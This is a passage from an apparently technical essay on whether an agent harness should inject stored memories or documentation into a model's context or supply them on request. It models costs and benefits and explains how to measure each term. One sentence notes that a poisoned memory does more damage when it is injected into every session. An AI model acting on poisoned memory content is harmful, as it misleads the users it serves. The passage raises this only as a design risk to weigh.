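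Better models can also change the other terms. A model that learned a framework's new interfaces during training gains less from the documentation, which lowers *V*. A model that is better at ignoring irrelevant memories lowers *h*, which favours injection. If a model requests the text in nearly every conversation, both *r* and *q* approach 1. The two designs then put the same text in the context, and only *D* matters. Injecting would usually be cheaper because it avoids the extra calls.

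### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the stored text is true. It doesn't account for attackers, even though a poisoned memory does more damage if the harness injects it into every session. It also doesn't account for the loss of privacy when a sensitive fact is sent with every request.

The rule also applies to each piece of text separately, but harm can grow faster than the number of pieces. If 50 facts each pass with *h* = 0.2, the total harm in a conversation that needs none of them could be 10 units, or more if the facts distract the model from its task. A long list also lowers each fact's *V*, as InMind's 200-line profile suggested. A developer with many candidates could rank them by their margin under the rule, add them in that order, and stop when the next one no longer improves results.

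Finally, the rule assumes that text is equally useful whether it is injected or requested. Vercel's results suggest otherwise, because an agent that nearly always opened the documentation skill still did worse than one with the injected index. A working note has the opposite problem, because the model may no longer use it by the time it matters. Separate values of *V* for injected and requested text would handle both cases.

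### Measuring the terms

A developer can estimate most of the terms by running the same tasks three times, once without the text, once with it injected, and once with it available on request. The tasks should include some that need the text and some that don't.

| Term | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| *V* | Improvement from absent to injected on tasks that need the text |
| *h* | Decline from absent to injected on the other tasks |
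| *r* | Share of tasks needing the text in which the on-request log shows that the model received it |
| *q* | The same share for the other tasks |
| *D* | Difference in price and waiting time between the injected and on-request runs |
| *p* | Share of real requests, sampled from actual use, that need the text |

*p* has to come from real use because test suites usually contain a much higher share of relevant tasks than ordinary work does. A person should decide beforehand which tasks need the text, because picking the tasks on which injection happened to help will inflate *V* by luck unless *V* is estimated from separate runs. People should also judge some of the answers used to estimate *h*, since automatic judges tend to favour answers that use memories more strongly than human judges do.

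In Vercel's test, the agent opened the skill in 44% of cases without being told to. If those cases had been spread evenly over the tasks and the skill had worked as well as the index, the pass rate would have risen by about 21 points, but it didn't rise at all. The agent may have opened the skill mostly on tasks it could already do, or failed to use what it read. A log for each task would help distinguish these explanations, which the overall figure can't do.

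Ferrazzi and colleagues' study allows an estimate of both *r* and *q*. They gave the agent equal numbers of questions inside and outside a knowledge base's subject. The agent searched for 97.7% of the relevant finance questions and almost none of the others. On claims that it had to check against Wikipedia, it searched for only 49.3% of the relevant ones. Its main fault there was searching too little (a low *r*). Ferrazzi and colleagues instead blame unnecessary searches, but their scores imply that it searched for only about 3% of the irrelevant questions. These values are approximate because the labels record whether a question fits the subject, not whether the model needed help with it.

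These estimates need many tasks. With 100 tasks that need the text, an *r* of 0.5 has a standard error of five percentage points. Small effects on quality are harder to detect, as Khatri's simulations showed. A rough estimate is enough for an allergy, because the result there holds for a wide range of values. The developer should repeat the measurements after changing the model or the harness, since both affect how often an agent opens a skill.
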